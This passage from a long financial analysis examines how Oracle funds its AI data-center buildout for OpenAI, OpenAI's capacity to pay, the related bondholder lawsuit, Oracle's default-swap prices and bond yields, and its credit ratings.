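Oracle would then have to get through June to November 2027 before its free cash flow turned positive. Two more dividends would take about $3 billion, so it could afford a shortfall of up to $13 billion in those six months, but only by running its cash down to nothing, which no large company would willingly do. If it spent $35 billion in that period, half of this year's $70 billion, its operations would need to produce at least $22 billion in cash to stay within that limit. That is possible, since they produced $11.7 billion in a single quarter without the large prepayments, though that quarter was a seasonally strong one.

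Oracle can plausibly keep its promise about the capital markets, but only by a small margin. If free cash flow turned positive six months late, and Oracle lost cash at its fiscal 2026 rate during those months, it would need another $12 billion. A few late buildings could cause such a delay. Oracle could respond without breaking its promise by slowing its equipment purchases, asking customers for more money in advance, or borrowing from suppliers.

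Oracle will also have to keep borrowing to replace old debt, which the promise allows. Of its borrowings at the end of August, $7.6 billion fell due within a year. Replacing old bonds doesn't increase Oracle's total debt, but it requires investors who are still willing to lend, and new debt at 7% or more may well cost more than the debt it replaces.

Morgan Stanley's estimate is probably too high as a forecast of Oracle's bond and share sales. It may be more accurate as a forecast of all the outside money Oracle uses, including vendor financing, leases, prepayments and refinancing.

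### "Fully funded"

On November 20, Oracle said it had "secured all the funding we need to fulfill our contract with OpenAI." It called itself the first hyperscaler, or very large cloud company, to be fully funded for the current round of investment. It said the financing it had described in October, including vendor financing, was "in place," and that any further talks with vendors were "just additional options."

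Oracle posted this on X a minute after the stock market closed, according to *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026). The company added that any media reports to the contrary would be "incorrect and wrong", without naming any. Its mention of vendors suggests that it was in talks with some of them and expected the press to find out.

"Fully funded" must mean that Oracle has identified a source for every dollar, because it does not already hold all the money. Its cash at the end of August and the November sales came to $57 billion, while its plans called for another $62 billion to $67 billion of capital spending by May 2027 and a further peak year after that. Some sources are firm, such as the money from the November sales, and others are forecasts, such as the cash its operations will produce in 2028. The statement carries the usual legal warning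 that actual results could differ materially.

Morgan Stanley was skeptical, pointing to vendor financing and Oracle's rising lease commitments, according to the news service 9fin, which AktienCheck cites in a December article also titled *Oracle Anleihen*. Both objections are consistent with what Oracle said. Oracle can be "funded" and still be going deeper into debt, because it owes money to any supplier that waits for payment. Oracle gave no figure for vendor financing in its October press release, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of the plan depends on it.

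In June, Jacob Bourne of the research firm eMarketer told Reuters that "the funding question is getting harder, not easier." He was reacting to a spending forecast well above what analysts expected, while Oracle's free cash flow was still negative. Oracle has since raised part of the money it needs by selling $40 billion of bonds and shares. Funding the rest depends on the data centers opening on time and OpenAI paying its bills.

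The statement also does not cover the developers' debt. Stack still has to refinance the $18 billion New Mexico loan, and Vantage has to refinance $38 billion in Texas and Wisconsin. Oracle does not owe that money, but it needs the buildings to fulfill the contract.

### The bondholders' suit

Some of Oracle's bondholders say the company misled them about its borrowing plans from the start. On January 14, 2026, they sued in a New York state court on behalf of investors who had bought the $18 billion of bonds that Oracle issued on September 25, 2025, two weeks after news of the $300 billion OpenAI contract. The bondholders say the $38 billion of loans for Texas and Wisconsin, which came seven weeks after the bond sale, surprised them, according to CNA's *Oracle sued by bondholders over losses tied to AI buildout*. Oracle's bonds lost value as investors saw more risk in them.

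Oracle's bond sale documents warned that it "may incur additional indebtedness in the future." The bondholders argue that "may" was misleading because Oracle was already planning to borrow more, according to *Oracle to Face Bondholders Who Say It Hid Its OpenAI Risk* (Ehsan, 2026). They also allege that the documents hid how heavily Oracle depended on building data centers for OpenAI. The defendants include Oracle, its chairman Larry Ellison, its former chief executive Safra Catz, its chief accounting officer Maria Smith, and 16 banks that underwrote the bonds.

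The suit relies on the Securities Act of 1933. Under that law, investors generally need to show only that the sale documents contained an important false statement or omission, not that anyone meant to deceive them.

On December 2, 2026, Justice Andrew Borrok refused Oracle's request to dismiss the case. He found it plausible that Oracle had misled investors about its overall credit, according to a report by the Chinese financial site CFi.CN. Ehsan cites an account of the decision in which the judge wrote that Oracle "could not speak a half-truth" by attributing the jump in its backlog to "certain significant cloud contracts." The ruling does not decide whether the allegations are true. Oracle had not commented on it by the next day.

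Oracle still has a good argument that it did not "incur" the $38 billion of debt, because the legal borrowers were Vantage's project companies. The bondholders can reply that the banks lent against Oracle's promise to pay rent, and that this affected Oracle's credit much as its own borrowing would have. JPMorgan and MUFG had committed money to the Texas campus in August 2025, a month before the bond sale, which helps the bondholders show that the borrowing was already under way. They would also have to show that Oracle knew about it, which seems very likely because Oracle was going to rent the campus.

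The claim about OpenAI looks weaker. The Wall Street Journal had reported the $300 billion contract on September 10, and OpenAI put the partnership at more than $300 billion on September 23, two days before Oracle issued the bonds. Any professional bond investor who followed the news would have known about the contract before buying. Under the 1933 Act, buyers who knew about an omission when they bought generally cannot recover their losses. But Oracle had not said how much of its backlog the contract made up, so investors could have known about the contract without knowing its share.

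The bondholders have not said how much they are seeking in damages. As a hypothetical example, if the whole $18 billion issue had lost 10% of its value, the damages could reach $1.8 billion, which Oracle could pay out of its cash. The next stage of the case may matter more to Oracle's lenders, because both sides will have to exchange documents, which could include the terms of the OpenAI contract and the share of Oracle's backlog that depends on it.

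## How much of Oracle's backlog depends on OpenAI, and can OpenAI pay?

OpenAI probably accounts for about 45% of Oracle's $664 billion backlog, although Oracle has never published the share. OpenAI has enough money for the contract's first payments, which start in 2027. But the payments average about $60 billion a year, so after that it will need far more revenue than it has today or much more money from investors.

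### What the backlog counts

Oracle reports its backlog as "remaining performance obligations". The figure includes customer payments and unpaid invoices for services Oracle has not yet delivered, plus the amounts it will bill later under signed contracts. It excludes some fees that vary with usage, so customers could end up paying more than the backlog shows.

Under ASC 606, the American revenue standard, a company can count a contract in its backlog only if it will probably collect the money. Passing this test is limited evidence of OpenAI's credit, because the seller may take into account that it can cut off a customer who stops paying. Once a contract passes, the seller reports the full price, with no deduction for the risk that the customer fails, and assumes that nobody will cancel or renegotiate. It repeats the test only if circumstances change significantly.

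If a customer can end a contract without a substantial penalty, the standard lets the company count only revenue from the period to which the customer is committed. So if Oracle's backlog includes all $300 billion, OpenAI can't end the contract early without a substantial penalty.

The backlog measures revenue, so it leaves out what Oracle must spend on rent, power and servers to earn it. Capefearadvisors explains that outsiders can't work out that cost because Oracle reports its AI contracts together with its software business. Their combined profit margin fell from 64% in fiscal 2024 to 59% in fiscal 2026. Oracle's managers told analysts in June that its newer types of contract were at least as profitable as the older ones, but gave no numbers.

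Most of the revenue is years away. In May 2026 Oracle expected to earn 12% of the backlog, about $77 billion, within a year. It expected 34% in the following two years, another 34% in the two years after that, and the remaining 20% after May 2031. By September, according to AlphaSense's *Oracle Corp Earnings*, Oracle expected to earn about half within three years, up from 46% in May.

Customers have so far paid for less than 5% of the backlog. Oracle held $15.4 billion of advance payments in May, and its cash flow statement for the summer implies that the total had reached about $31 billion by the end of August.

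### OpenAI's share

The table compares the $300 billion contract with the backlog Oracle reported at the end of each quarter.

| End of | Backlog | Increase in the quarter | $300 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | $455 billion | $317 billion | 66% |
| November 2025 | $523 billion | $68 billion | 57% |
| February 2026 | $553 billion | $29 billion | 54% |
| May 2026 | $638 billion | $85 billion | 47% |
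| August 2026 | $664 billion | $26 billion | 45% |

Oracle reports its total backlog, but OpenAI's share of it is an estimate. In its annual report, Oracle says only that parts of its cloud business are "more concentrated among a number of large customers". The $300 billion contract figure comes from the press and OpenAI, not from Oracle.

Oracle's numbers are consistent with a $300 billion contract. Oracle said it signed four multibillion-dollar contracts with three customers in the summer of 2025. Its backlog rose by $317 billion that quarter, net of the revenue it earned, which was at most $15 billion. Oracle therefore signed no more than about $332 billion of new business, and OpenAI's contract would make up at least 90% of it.

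The true share could be higher than 45%, because OpenAI also uses the original Abilene campus, which is separate from the 4.5-gigawatt agreement, and may have signed some of Oracle's later contracts. It could be lower if OpenAI can cancel part of the contract or if part of the price varies with usage.

Lenders should care more about OpenAI's share of Oracle's revenue in the years when their loans fall due. Between June 2027 and May 2031, Oracle expects to earn 68% of its May 2026 backlog, or about $108 billion a year. An average of $60 billion a year from OpenAI would be 55% of that. If OpenAI's payments start low and rise, its share will be smaller at first and larger around 2030.

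Oracle's annual report due in mid-2027 could contain the first audited figure for OpenAI's payments. Companies must disclose how much revenue they get from any customer that provides 10% or more of the total, though they need not name the customer. Oracle had no such customer in fiscal 2026. AlphaSense reports that Oracle has now delivered 618 megawatts at Abilene. At the $300 billion contract's average price of $13.3 billion a year per gigawatt, that capacity would bring in $8.2 billion a year. This is about 9% of the $90 billion of revenue Oracle forecasts for fiscal 2027, close to the disclosure threshold.

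### Who else is in the backlog?

OpenAI's estimated share of the backlog has fallen because Oracle signed other customers. In December 2025, Oracle credited that quarter's backlog growth to new commitments from Meta, Nvidia and others. Meta is a much safer customer than OpenAI because it has a large, profitable advertising business. Nvidia is also very profitable, but it supplies many of Oracle's chips, so a slump in AI spending would hurt a company that is both a customer and a supplier of Oracle.

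Oracle has not named the customers behind most of the growth since then. It says most of the growth between December and May came from contracts in which customers prepay for the chips or supply their own. In June 2026 co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk told analysts that Oracle had signed $67 billion of AI infrastructure contracts, according to Zacks. Oracle signed more than $30 billion of further AI contracts over the summer.

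Those contracts reduce Oracle's dependence on OpenAI, though perhaps by less than the table suggests. If the May backlog includes the $75 billion of prepaid and customer-supplied hardware, as capefearadvisors reads it, much of that amount covers the cost of chips. Without the $75 billion, OpenAI's share of the May backlog would be 53% instead of 47%.

### OpenAI's income and its bills

The latest account of OpenAI's finances is *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (Hindustan Times, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article from early December. *曝 OpenAI 今年 Q4 营收未能跟上内部目标* (杨, 2026) cites Bloomberg for OpenAI's third-quarter revenue.

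| OpenAI's finances | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $10 billion |
| Adjusted operating loss, July to September 2026 | about $10.9 billion |
| Annualized revenue, end of November 2026 | about $50 billion |
| Funds on its balance sheet, end of September 2026 | more than $130 billion |
| Computing commitments to the end of the decade | about $750 billion |
| Oracle contract, average year | about $60 billion |

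The average yearly payment to Oracle is larger than OpenAI's annualized revenue. Annualized revenue combines active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage, so when the business is growing, it exceeds the revenue OpenAI has earned.

The operating loss in the table is calculated from an operating margin of minus 109%, which one unnamed person disclosed. The margin was minus 150% in the previous quarter, when revenue was about $6.8 billion. OpenAI therefore lost less per dollar of revenue, but its operating loss rose from about $10.2 billion to $10.9 billion.

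OpenAI's growth and fundraising give some reason to think it can pay. Its revenue was running at roughly $10 billion a year when it signed the contract in the summer of 2025, and has grown about fivefold since then. It also raised $110 billion in February 2026, including $30 billion from SoftBank, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI missed sales, user targets, fueling spending concerns* (2026).

But Oracle is only one of the suppliers OpenAI has to pay. OpenAI's $750 billion of commitments comes to more than $180 billion a year through the end of 2030, over twice its total spending rate in the third quarter. An earlier figure of $1.4 trillion may cover a longer period, so OpenAI hasn't necessarily cut its plans.

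The next table shows how fast OpenAI's revenue would have to grow for the company to meet those commitments, assuming revenue starts at $50 billion in 2026 and grows at the same rate every year.

| Yearly growth | Revenue in 2030 | Total revenue, 2027 to 2030 | Left after $750 billion of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $143 billion | $402 billion | −$348 billion |
| 50% | $253 billion | $609 billion | −$141 billion |
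| 70% | $418 billion | $893 billion | +$143 billion |

OpenAI's revenue would have to grow just over 60% a year to match its computing commitments, and that would leave nothing for salaries or other costs. The $130 billion it already has would cover most of the shortfall if revenue grew 50% a year, but well under half if revenue grew 30%.

In November 2025, HSBC estimated that OpenAI would need another $207 billion of funding even if its revenue passed $200 billion by 2030, Edwards reported. The February round has since supplied about half of that.

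OpenAI's $130 billion would run out around November 2028 if it paid Oracle $30 billion in the year from June 2027 and $60 billion a year after that, while its revenue stayed at $50 billion a year and its other costs stayed at their third-quarter level. Revenue will probably grow, which would make the money last longer, but this estimate also ignores the rising bills from OpenAI's other suppliers, which would use it up sooner.

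OpenAI can very probably pay in 2027, but its ability to pay is in serious doubt from late 2028. By then it may have raised money by going public, which it is considering for 2027. Anthropic, its main rival, recently raised $81 billion in the largest public offering ever. The same sum would cover OpenAI's average payments to Oracle for 16 months.

### The missed target

The Wall Street Journal reported in December that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter. That implies an outlook of about $62 billion. The Journal's unnamed sources largely blamed a weak reception for GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model. Oracle's shares and bonds fell on the news.

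CNA reported this as a missed fourth-quarter target, but the quarter had a month left and the 20% figure came from one person. An OpenAI spokesman replied that most of the technology's economic potential was still ahead, and pointed to advertising and cybersecurity as new sources of income. Advertising in ChatGPT was bringing in $3 billion a year, about 5% of OpenAI's average annual payment to Oracle.

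Two flat months are weak evidence about OpenAI's revenue in 2029, especially after a quarter of nearly 50% growth. But OpenAI had fallen short before. In April the Journal reported that it had missed several monthly sales targets, and that chief financial officer Sarah Friar had told colleagues OpenAI might be unable to afford its future computing if sales grew too slowly.

Investors seem to have become more cautious as well. OpenAI recently cut the size and target valuation of its latest funding round, though the round still valued it at $1.25 trillion. This is a problem for Oracle's lenders because OpenAI will most need to raise money when its sales are weak, which is also when raising it will be hardest.

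### Could Oracle rent the capacity to someone else?

Oracle's best defense is that computing capacity is scarce, so another customer would take whatever OpenAI gave up. Current demand supports this. Oracle's customers were using 97.9% of its AI chips in the summer of 2026, and Oracle renewed or resold capacity for 20% more than under the previous contracts, according to AlphaSense. Even older chips were gaining value. Crusoe's quick deal with Microsoft at Abilene also shows that large customers want sites like these.

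The main weakness is scale. Oracle delivered 850 megawatts over the summer, 73% of its total for all of fiscal 2026. The OpenAI contract covers 4.5 gigawatts, almost four times that year's total. A 20% premium on the small amount of capacity that comes up for renewal is weak evidence of the price Oracle would get for 4.5 gigawatts at once.

The price would also depend on why OpenAI had stopped paying. Oracle's defense would work well if OpenAI had lost its customers to Anthropic, which would then need more computing and might well rent the same machines. If demand for AI in general had fallen, the defense would work badly because rivals would be trying to get rid of capacity too.

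The servers' age would reduce the price further. Oracle spreads the cost of its servers over six years, so $10 billion of servers installed in 2027 would still be worth $5 billion in its accounts in 2030. By then a new customer could choose much newer chips. The 20% premium is evidence that old chips can hold their value during a shortage, but Oracle could not count on one.

A working campus such as Abilene would be easier to fill than the New Mexico site, which has no power plant yet. Only a handful of companies could rent a whole gigawatt, and several of them, including Microsoft, Google and Amazon, run their own clouds. These cloud companies might want the building and its power connection but prefer to install their own machines.

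Microsoft is reportedly winding down a 2023 deal to rent computing from Oracle, even though it leased the Abilene expansion directly from Crusoe in 2026. This suggests that a large cloud company may be willing to do without Oracle when it can get its own buildings. But the evidence is limited, because Microsoft's reasons are not public, the deal was presumably far smaller than OpenAI's, and Oracle may have rented the same machines to someone else for more.

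A customer that replaced OpenAI but wanted only the building would still help the developers' lenders. The developers have about $70 billion of debt on the four campuses in Shackelford County, Wisconsin, New Mexico and Michigan. If the ratio of rent to debt is the same as in the earlier example of a project company, Oracle will owe about $8.7 billion a year in rent, roughly a seventh of OpenAI's average annual payment. Much of the rest of that payment has to cover chips, power and Oracle's profit. Oracle could therefore sublet the space for enough to cover its rent and still lose heavily on the chips.

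Oracle would also need time to find a new customer. Six months without one would cost it $30 billion in revenue at the contract's average rate, and it would still owe rent. If OpenAI went bankrupt, the law would normally give it time to decide whether to keep the contract, and Oracle could not freely promise the machines to anyone else until OpenAI decided.

### If OpenAI pays late, pays less or stops

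OpenAI pays Oracle for computing. Oracle uses that money and its other income to pay rent to the project companies and interest to its own bondholders. The project companies use the rent to pay their lenders. Oracle owes the rent even if OpenAI doesn't pay, so Oracle would take the first losses.

| OpenAI | Effect on Oracle | Lenders to the project companies | Owners of Oracle's bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
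| Pays three months late | about $15 billion short for a time | receive payments on time | receive payments on time |
| Pays 25% less | loses about $15 billion a year | still receive payments, but refinancing costs more | still receive payments, but the bonds are riskier |
| Stops paying | loses about $60 billion a year until it finds new customers | depend on Oracle's other income and on refinancing | depend on Oracle's other income |

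The amounts assume an average year of the contract. A late payment of $15 billion would be about as much as all the cash S&P forecasts Oracle will have in May 2027. Oracle could also draw on a $10 billion credit line, which it had not used by May 2026. The banks providing that line require Oracle's earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization to be at least three times its net interest cost.

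Renegotiation seems more likely than a complete stop. Oracle would struggle to find other customers for 4.5 gigawatts quickly, so OpenAI would be in a strong position to ask for better terms. A 25% price cut would eliminate about half of the $30 billion in free cash flow that Oracle forecasts for fiscal 2029, before tax savings. OpenAI could instead ask to spread the same $300 billion over seven years, which would lower its average payment to $43 billion a year without reducing Oracle's backlog.

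If OpenAI stopped paying altogether, Oracle could claim damages, but it would normally have to share OpenAI's remaining assets with other unsecured creditors. Oracle might also have to write down the value of its servers. Before tax, a $20 billion write-down would reduce the shareholders' equity that Oracle reported in August 2026 by about 30%.

Oracle could probably still pay its rent and interest for some time. In the summer of 2026 it earned $10.1 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization, a rate of about $40 billion a year. After paying $8.7 billion of rent on four campuses without a paying customer, it would have nearly $32 billion left to cover about $6.5 billion of interest on its debts, including the November bonds. The actual margin is smaller, because some of the $40 billion already comes from OpenAI and empty data centers have other costs. Oracle would also have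 to stop buying chips, and anything it borrowed from suppliers in the meantime would add to its bills.

If OpenAI failed before the buildings opened, Oracle would lose less than if it failed soon afterward, because Oracle buys most of its equipment late in construction. Oracle would still be committed to the leases, but it could avoid buying chips for the last buildings that no customer had agreed to rent.

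Of the $130 billion Oracle owed in May 2026, $90 billion falls due after May 2031. This gives its bondholders one protection, because if Oracle lost its largest customer, it would not have to refinance most of its debt soon afterward.

The banks that lent to the project companies have much less time. If OpenAI ran short of money in late 2028, Vantage and Stack would have at most about three years to refinance their construction loans with new investors. If they couldn't, the loans could default even if Oracle had never missed a rent payment. The Michigan bond has no such deadline, because Related Digital repays it gradually until 2045.

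## What do default insurance, bond yields, share prices and credit ratings say about Oracle?

In early December 2026, investors demanded about as much extra interest on Oracle's bonds as on an average junk bond, while all three large rating agencies still rated the company investment grade. Both measures affect the banks that lent to Oracle's landlords, because market prices determine what the next lender will charge and ratings determine which investors may lend.

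### Who buys default insurance on Oracle?

If Oracle goes bankrupt or misses a bond payment, the seller of a credit default swap pays the buyer the part of the debt that bondholders lose. If Oracle's bonds were worth 40 cents on the dollar after a default, a buyer with $10 million of insurance would receive $6 million.

Buyers of default insurance don't have to own any Oracle bonds, so some are betting that the company's credit will weaken, while others are hedging. In November 2025, Morgan Stanley's analysts wrote that construction loans for sites with Oracle as the future tenant might be driving more of the hedging than Oracle's own debt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Morgan Stanley warns Oracle its credit protection nearing record high* (2025). The hedge fund Saba Capital had been selling insurance on Oracle and other technology companies to lenders, a source told Reuters, according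 to CNA's *Explainer-What are credit default swaps and why are investors watching Oracle's?*.

Suppose a bank holds $900 million of the New Mexico loan and earns a margin of 2.5 percentage points, or $22.5 million a year once the developer has drawn the money. In late November 2025, insuring that amount against an Oracle default for five years cost about $11 million a year, or about half the margin. At the price of December 4, 2026, it would cost nearly $35 million a year, so a bank that had waited until then to insure the full amount would lose money on the loan every year.

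A swap on Oracle is also an imperfect hedge, because it pays nothing if the New Mexico campus never gets power and its project company defaults while Oracle stays solvent.

### The price of insurance since 2025

A five-year swap on Oracle cost roughly 50 basis points in late September 2025, judging by the Hindustan Times report that the price quadrupled over the next six months. The table shows later prices. Data companies collect quotes from different dealers at different times of day, so their figures don't match exactly.

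| Date | Basis points a year | Data provider |
|---|---|---|
| November 25, 2025 | 125 | ICE |
| December 11, 2025 | 139 | S&P Global Market Intelligence |
| Late March 2026 | 199 | not named |
| July 20, 2026 | 203 | ICE |
| Shortly before August 4, 2026 | 215 | not named |
| November 2, 2026 | about 300 | not named |
| November 25, 2026 | 377 | S&P |
| December 4, 2026 | 385 | Markit |
| December 4, 2026, morning | 393 | ICE |

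The December 2025 price comes from CNA's *Cost of insuring Oracle debt against default surges*, and the last Markit price from CNA's *Oracle's five-year CDS widens to new peak, bond yield hits record high*. AktienCheck published two figures for November 25, 2026, 377 in *Oracle Anleihen* and about 356 in *Die Aktien feiern, der Kreditmarkt warnt*. Because these differ by about 20 points, it is safer to compare only prices from the same provider. The price more than tripled in just over a year, according to ICE's figures.

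Because the prices come from different sources, it is unclear when Oracle's default insurance first passed its 2008 record of 198. The March price of 199 would have done so, but ICE did not record a new peak until July 17, when its price reached 198.23, according to NDTV Profit's *Oracle Credit Risk Hits Near 18-Year High On AI Debt Load Angst*. The March figure was probably either an intraday price or from another provider.

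Morgan Stanley's analysts warned in their November 2025 note that the price could approach 200 if Oracle said little about how it would finance its data centers. After Oracle published a plan in February 2026, a measure of its credit risk fell by the most since April 2021, according to The Star's *Oracle US$25bil bond frenzy helps ease fears* (2026), but the relief lasted less than two months.

### What chance of default does the price imply?

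Suppose a seller insures $100 of Oracle's debt for $3.85 a year and expects bondholders to recover 40% after a default, the market's usual assumption. A default would cost the seller $60. The seller breaks even if the yearly chance of default, multiplied by $60, equals $3.85:

yearly default rate = price ÷ (1 − recovery) = 3.85% ÷ 0.6 = 6.4%

If that rate holds for five years, the chance of at least one default is 1 − e^(−5 × 0.064), or about 27%.

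| Price in basis points | Implied yearly default rate | Implied chance over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 2.1% | 10% |
| 203 | 3.4% | 16% |
| 385 | 6.4% | 27% |

The result depends heavily on the recovery rate, which nobody knows in advance. With a recovery of 20%, the five-year chance of default falls to 21%. With 60%, which is conceivable for a company with a profitable software business, it rises to 38%. The chance is higher because the seller would lose less in a default, so the same premium implies that default is more likely.

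Investors probably think the true chance that Oracle will default within five years is well below 27%. Sellers of default insurance charge more than their expected loss because Oracle would be most likely to default in a general AI slump, when they would be losing money on many other investments too. If half of the premium were compensation for that risk, the five-year chance would be about 15%. That is still far above the historical rate for companies rated BBB-, only a few percent of which have defaulted within five years.

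Hedging also pushes up the price of default insurance, because a bank that wants to reduce its exposure to Oracle may pay more than it thinks the insurance is worth. Morgan Stanley's analysts expected some banks to cancel their hedges after selling their loans. But buyers had taken almost all of the Vantage loans by April 2026, and the price of insurance nearly doubled after that, so hedging by the original underwriting banks does not explain the later rise well.

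Trading is also thin. CNA reports that even large companies' swaps sometimes trade fewer than ten times a day, and that one small trade can move the price a lot. Oracle's swaps traded an average of $75 million a day in the third quarter of 2025, up 650% from a year earlier but tiny compared with Oracle's debt of about $100 billion. A one-day jump of 20 basis points therefore means little, but thin trading can't easily explain a rise that continued for a year and also showed up in Oracle's bonds.

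### Bond yields in February and November

Oracle sold bonds with similar maturities in February and November 2026. The February rates come from Oracle's *Issuer Free Writing Prospectus* (2026) and the November rates from Oracle (2026).

| Year due | Interest rate, February | Interest rate, November | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 4.55% | 7.00% | 2.45 |
| 2031 | 4.95% | 7.45% | 2.50 |
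| 2033 | 5.35% | 7.85% | 2.50 |
| 2036 (February), 2037 (November) | 5.70% | 8.00% | 2.30 |
| 2046 | 6.55% | 8.65% | 2.10 |

The American government also had to pay more to borrow, so part of the increase had nothing to do with Oracle. The next table shows Oracle's premium, which is the yield on its bonds of about ten years minus the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds. Investors treat Treasury bonds as nearly free of default risk.

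| | Sale in February | Sale in November | Trading on December 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle bond | 5.7%, due 2036 | 8%, due 2037 | 5.7%, due 2036 |
| Yield | 5.7% | 8.0% | 8.9% |
| Ten-year Treasury yield | about 4.3% | about 5.1% | about 5.0% |
| Oracle's premium | 1.4 points | 2.9 points | 3.9 points |

Oracle's premium accounts for about two-thirds of the rise between the two sales and more than three-quarters of the rise up to December. The bond that yielded 8.91% on December 4 is the one Oracle sold in February (*Oracle Anleihe 2036*, 2026), so the first and last columns compare the same debt. Its premium was 2.05 points on July 20, according to NDTV Profit.

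The change looks larger over a longer period. Oracle's *Final Pricing Term Sheet* (2025) shows that in September 2025, two weeks after news of the OpenAI contract, Oracle borrowed for five years at 0.75 percentage points over Treasuries. In November 2026, even its three-year notes paid about 2.4 points more than Treasuries.

The 2036 bond, which sold at close to its face value in February, had fallen to about 80 cents on the dollar by December 4. Higher Treasury yields alone would have reduced it to about 95 cents, so most of the loss came from a rise in Oracle's premium over Treasury yields. The paper loss on the whole $5 billion issue was about $1 billion.

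These yields also make new construction loans harder to sell. On December 4, Oracle's 2031 bond yielded 8.47%, at least 3.4 percentage points more than Treasuries. A new loan on Vantage's terms would pay 2.5 points over its benchmark and give the lender a weaker claim on Oracle. Even a bank below its cap would have little reason to make that loan when it could buy Oracle's own bonds.

### Why did so many investors want the November bonds?

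Investors ordered up to $38 billion of the $10 billion of bonds, but the high yield helps explain the demand. Oracle offered about 0.3 percentage points more than its existing bonds were paying, according to The Daily Upside, and those bonds were already cheap. Its longest notes paid 3.35 points more than Treasuries. Three days later, the average premium was 0.93 points for investment-grade bonds and 3.48 for junk bonds, according to *Oracle Anleihe* (2026). This comparison slightly overstates Oracle's weakness, because a 20-year note usually carries a higher premium than the shorter bonds that dominate the junk market.

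Order books also exaggerate demand, because investors who expect to receive only part of their order tend to ask for more than they want. Oracle's $18 billion bond sale in September 2025 drew nearly $88 billion of orders, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle Raises $18 Billion in Second-Biggest Bond Sale This Year* (2025). That was almost five times the amount for sale, compared with just under four times in November 2026, even though the 2025 price was far less generous to investors.

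The orders show that Oracle could still borrow $10 billion in a day. The premium was higher than in February, which adds about $150 million a year to the interest on the new bonds, a small amount for a company earning about $40 billion a year before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization. Higher yields will add more to Oracle's interest costs as it replaces its older, cheaper debt.

### The share price

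Oracle's shares closed at about $328 on September 10, 2025, the day after the company reported its $455 billion backlog. They began 2026 at about $195 and fell further early in the year. They recovered to around $250 by June, then halved to $129 by early August, according to Ranganathan in *Analysis-Oracle Corp goes for high-stakes ratings gamble in AI strategy*.

Oracle's shares closed at $130.67 on October 30, two days after the company promised to limit its fundraising. They fell 8.8% to $119.22 on November 2, when Oracle announced the sale of $20 billion of bonds and stock, according to dpa-AFX's *Oracle Prices $20 Bln Stock And Notes Offering At $116/Shr* (2026). They touched $99.34 on November 25, recovered a little, then dropped 7.8% on December 4 to their lowest in more than three years. At around $100, they were about 70% below their September 2025 peak.

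A falling share price does not necessarily mean that the debt has become riskier. Selling new stock, for example, dilutes existing shareholders but gives lenders a larger cushion against losses. In November, however, both groups became more worried, and the cost of default insurance rose by more than 50 basis points in the month after Oracle sold the stock.

Oracle's share price matters to lenders because selling new shares is the company's best way to raise money without adding to its debt. At the September 2025 peak, Oracle could have raised $10 billion by selling about 30 million shares. At $100 a share, it would need to sell 100 million, or more than 3% of the company. That is still quite possible, since at that price the stock market valued Oracle at about $300 billion, more than twice what it had borrowed.

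### What the rating agencies decided

| Agency | Rating | Steps above junk | Outlook | Last decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P | BBB- | one | stable | cut on July 9, 2026 |
| Moody's | Baa2 (equal to BBB) | two | negative | kept on November 2, 2026 |
| Fitch | BBB | two | stable | kept on November 2, 2026 |

A negative outlook means that an agency may well cut the rating within the next year or two.

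S&P admitted in July that it had underestimated how much Oracle would have to invest, according to PPC Land's *S&P cuts Oracle to BBB- as AI buildout widens cash deficit* (2026). The agency raised its forecast of Oracle's capital spending in fiscal 2027 from $60 billion to as much as $95 billion, mainly because components had become more expensive and Oracle had won new contracts. It also raised its forecast of Oracle's cash shortfall that year from $24 billion to nearly $42 billion.

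S&P also thinks Oracle is becoming a riskier kind of business. It expects cloud infrastructure to grow from 27% of revenue in fiscal 2026 to almost 60% in fiscal 2028, replacing much steadier software income. It estimates that OpenAI accounts for about half of the backlog, and warns that Oracle might have to rent its data centers to others on worse terms if OpenAI could not pay. More companies, including SpaceX, are renting out computing capacity, which could make new tenants harder to find.

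S&P could cut the rating again if it expects Oracle's debt to stay above 4.5 times its yearly earnings, no longer expects positive free cash flow by fiscal 2029, or loses confidence in Oracle's AI strategy or the industry. S&P analyst Andrew Chang expects the ratio to peak at 4.4, Ranganathan reports. Earnings only 2.2% below forecast would push it to 4.5, but S&P would act only if it expected the problem to last.

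Moody's is more worried about Oracle's future than its higher rating suggests. It estimates that Oracle's AI build-out could cost more than $500 billion, including chips and leased buildings, according to 东方财富网's *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望* (2026). Its outlook is negative because of that cost, uncertainty about funding, and Oracle's dependence on OpenAI. Moody's put Oracle's free cash flow at minus $35 billion for the year to August 2026, a larger shortfall than in Oracle's own figures, probably because Moody's also subtracts dividends.

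Fitch is the least concerned of the rating agencies. It considers Oracle's $37 billion of cash and securities, together with the $20 billion from November, enough for its near-term investment, according to 东方财富网's *惠誉确认甲骨文“BBB”发行人评级* (2026). Only about $10 billion of debt falls due in fiscal 2028, and Fitch expects Oracle to refinance it. Fitch also forecasts that Oracle's revenue will exceed $180 billion in 2029, nearly three times the fiscal 2026 figure, and that its capital spending will be much lower that year.

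### Are the ratings too generous?

In a call with investors on July 13, S&P acknowledged that Oracle's credit measures were not investment grade at the time, and said it was giving the company time to prove its business case. Koharki (2026), an accounting professor at Purdue University, argues in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call* that S&P has little basis for waiting. He notes that S&P called Oracle a "show me" story, said it was always catching up with Oracle's spending plans, and described AI computing as a business without a lasting competitive advantage.

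Koharki also argues that S&P's forecasts are inconsistent. In them, Oracle's debt rises 412% from 2022 to 2028 but its interest costs rise only 271%, which he says is possible only if Oracle's interest rate falls sharply. The gap may instead reflect how leases are counted. Oracle's debt minus its cash was about $54 billion in 2022, and a 412% increase would bring that to $277 billion, twice its present borrowings. S&P's debt forecast therefore almost certainly includes leases, and Oracle records the cost of most of its leases as rent, not interest.

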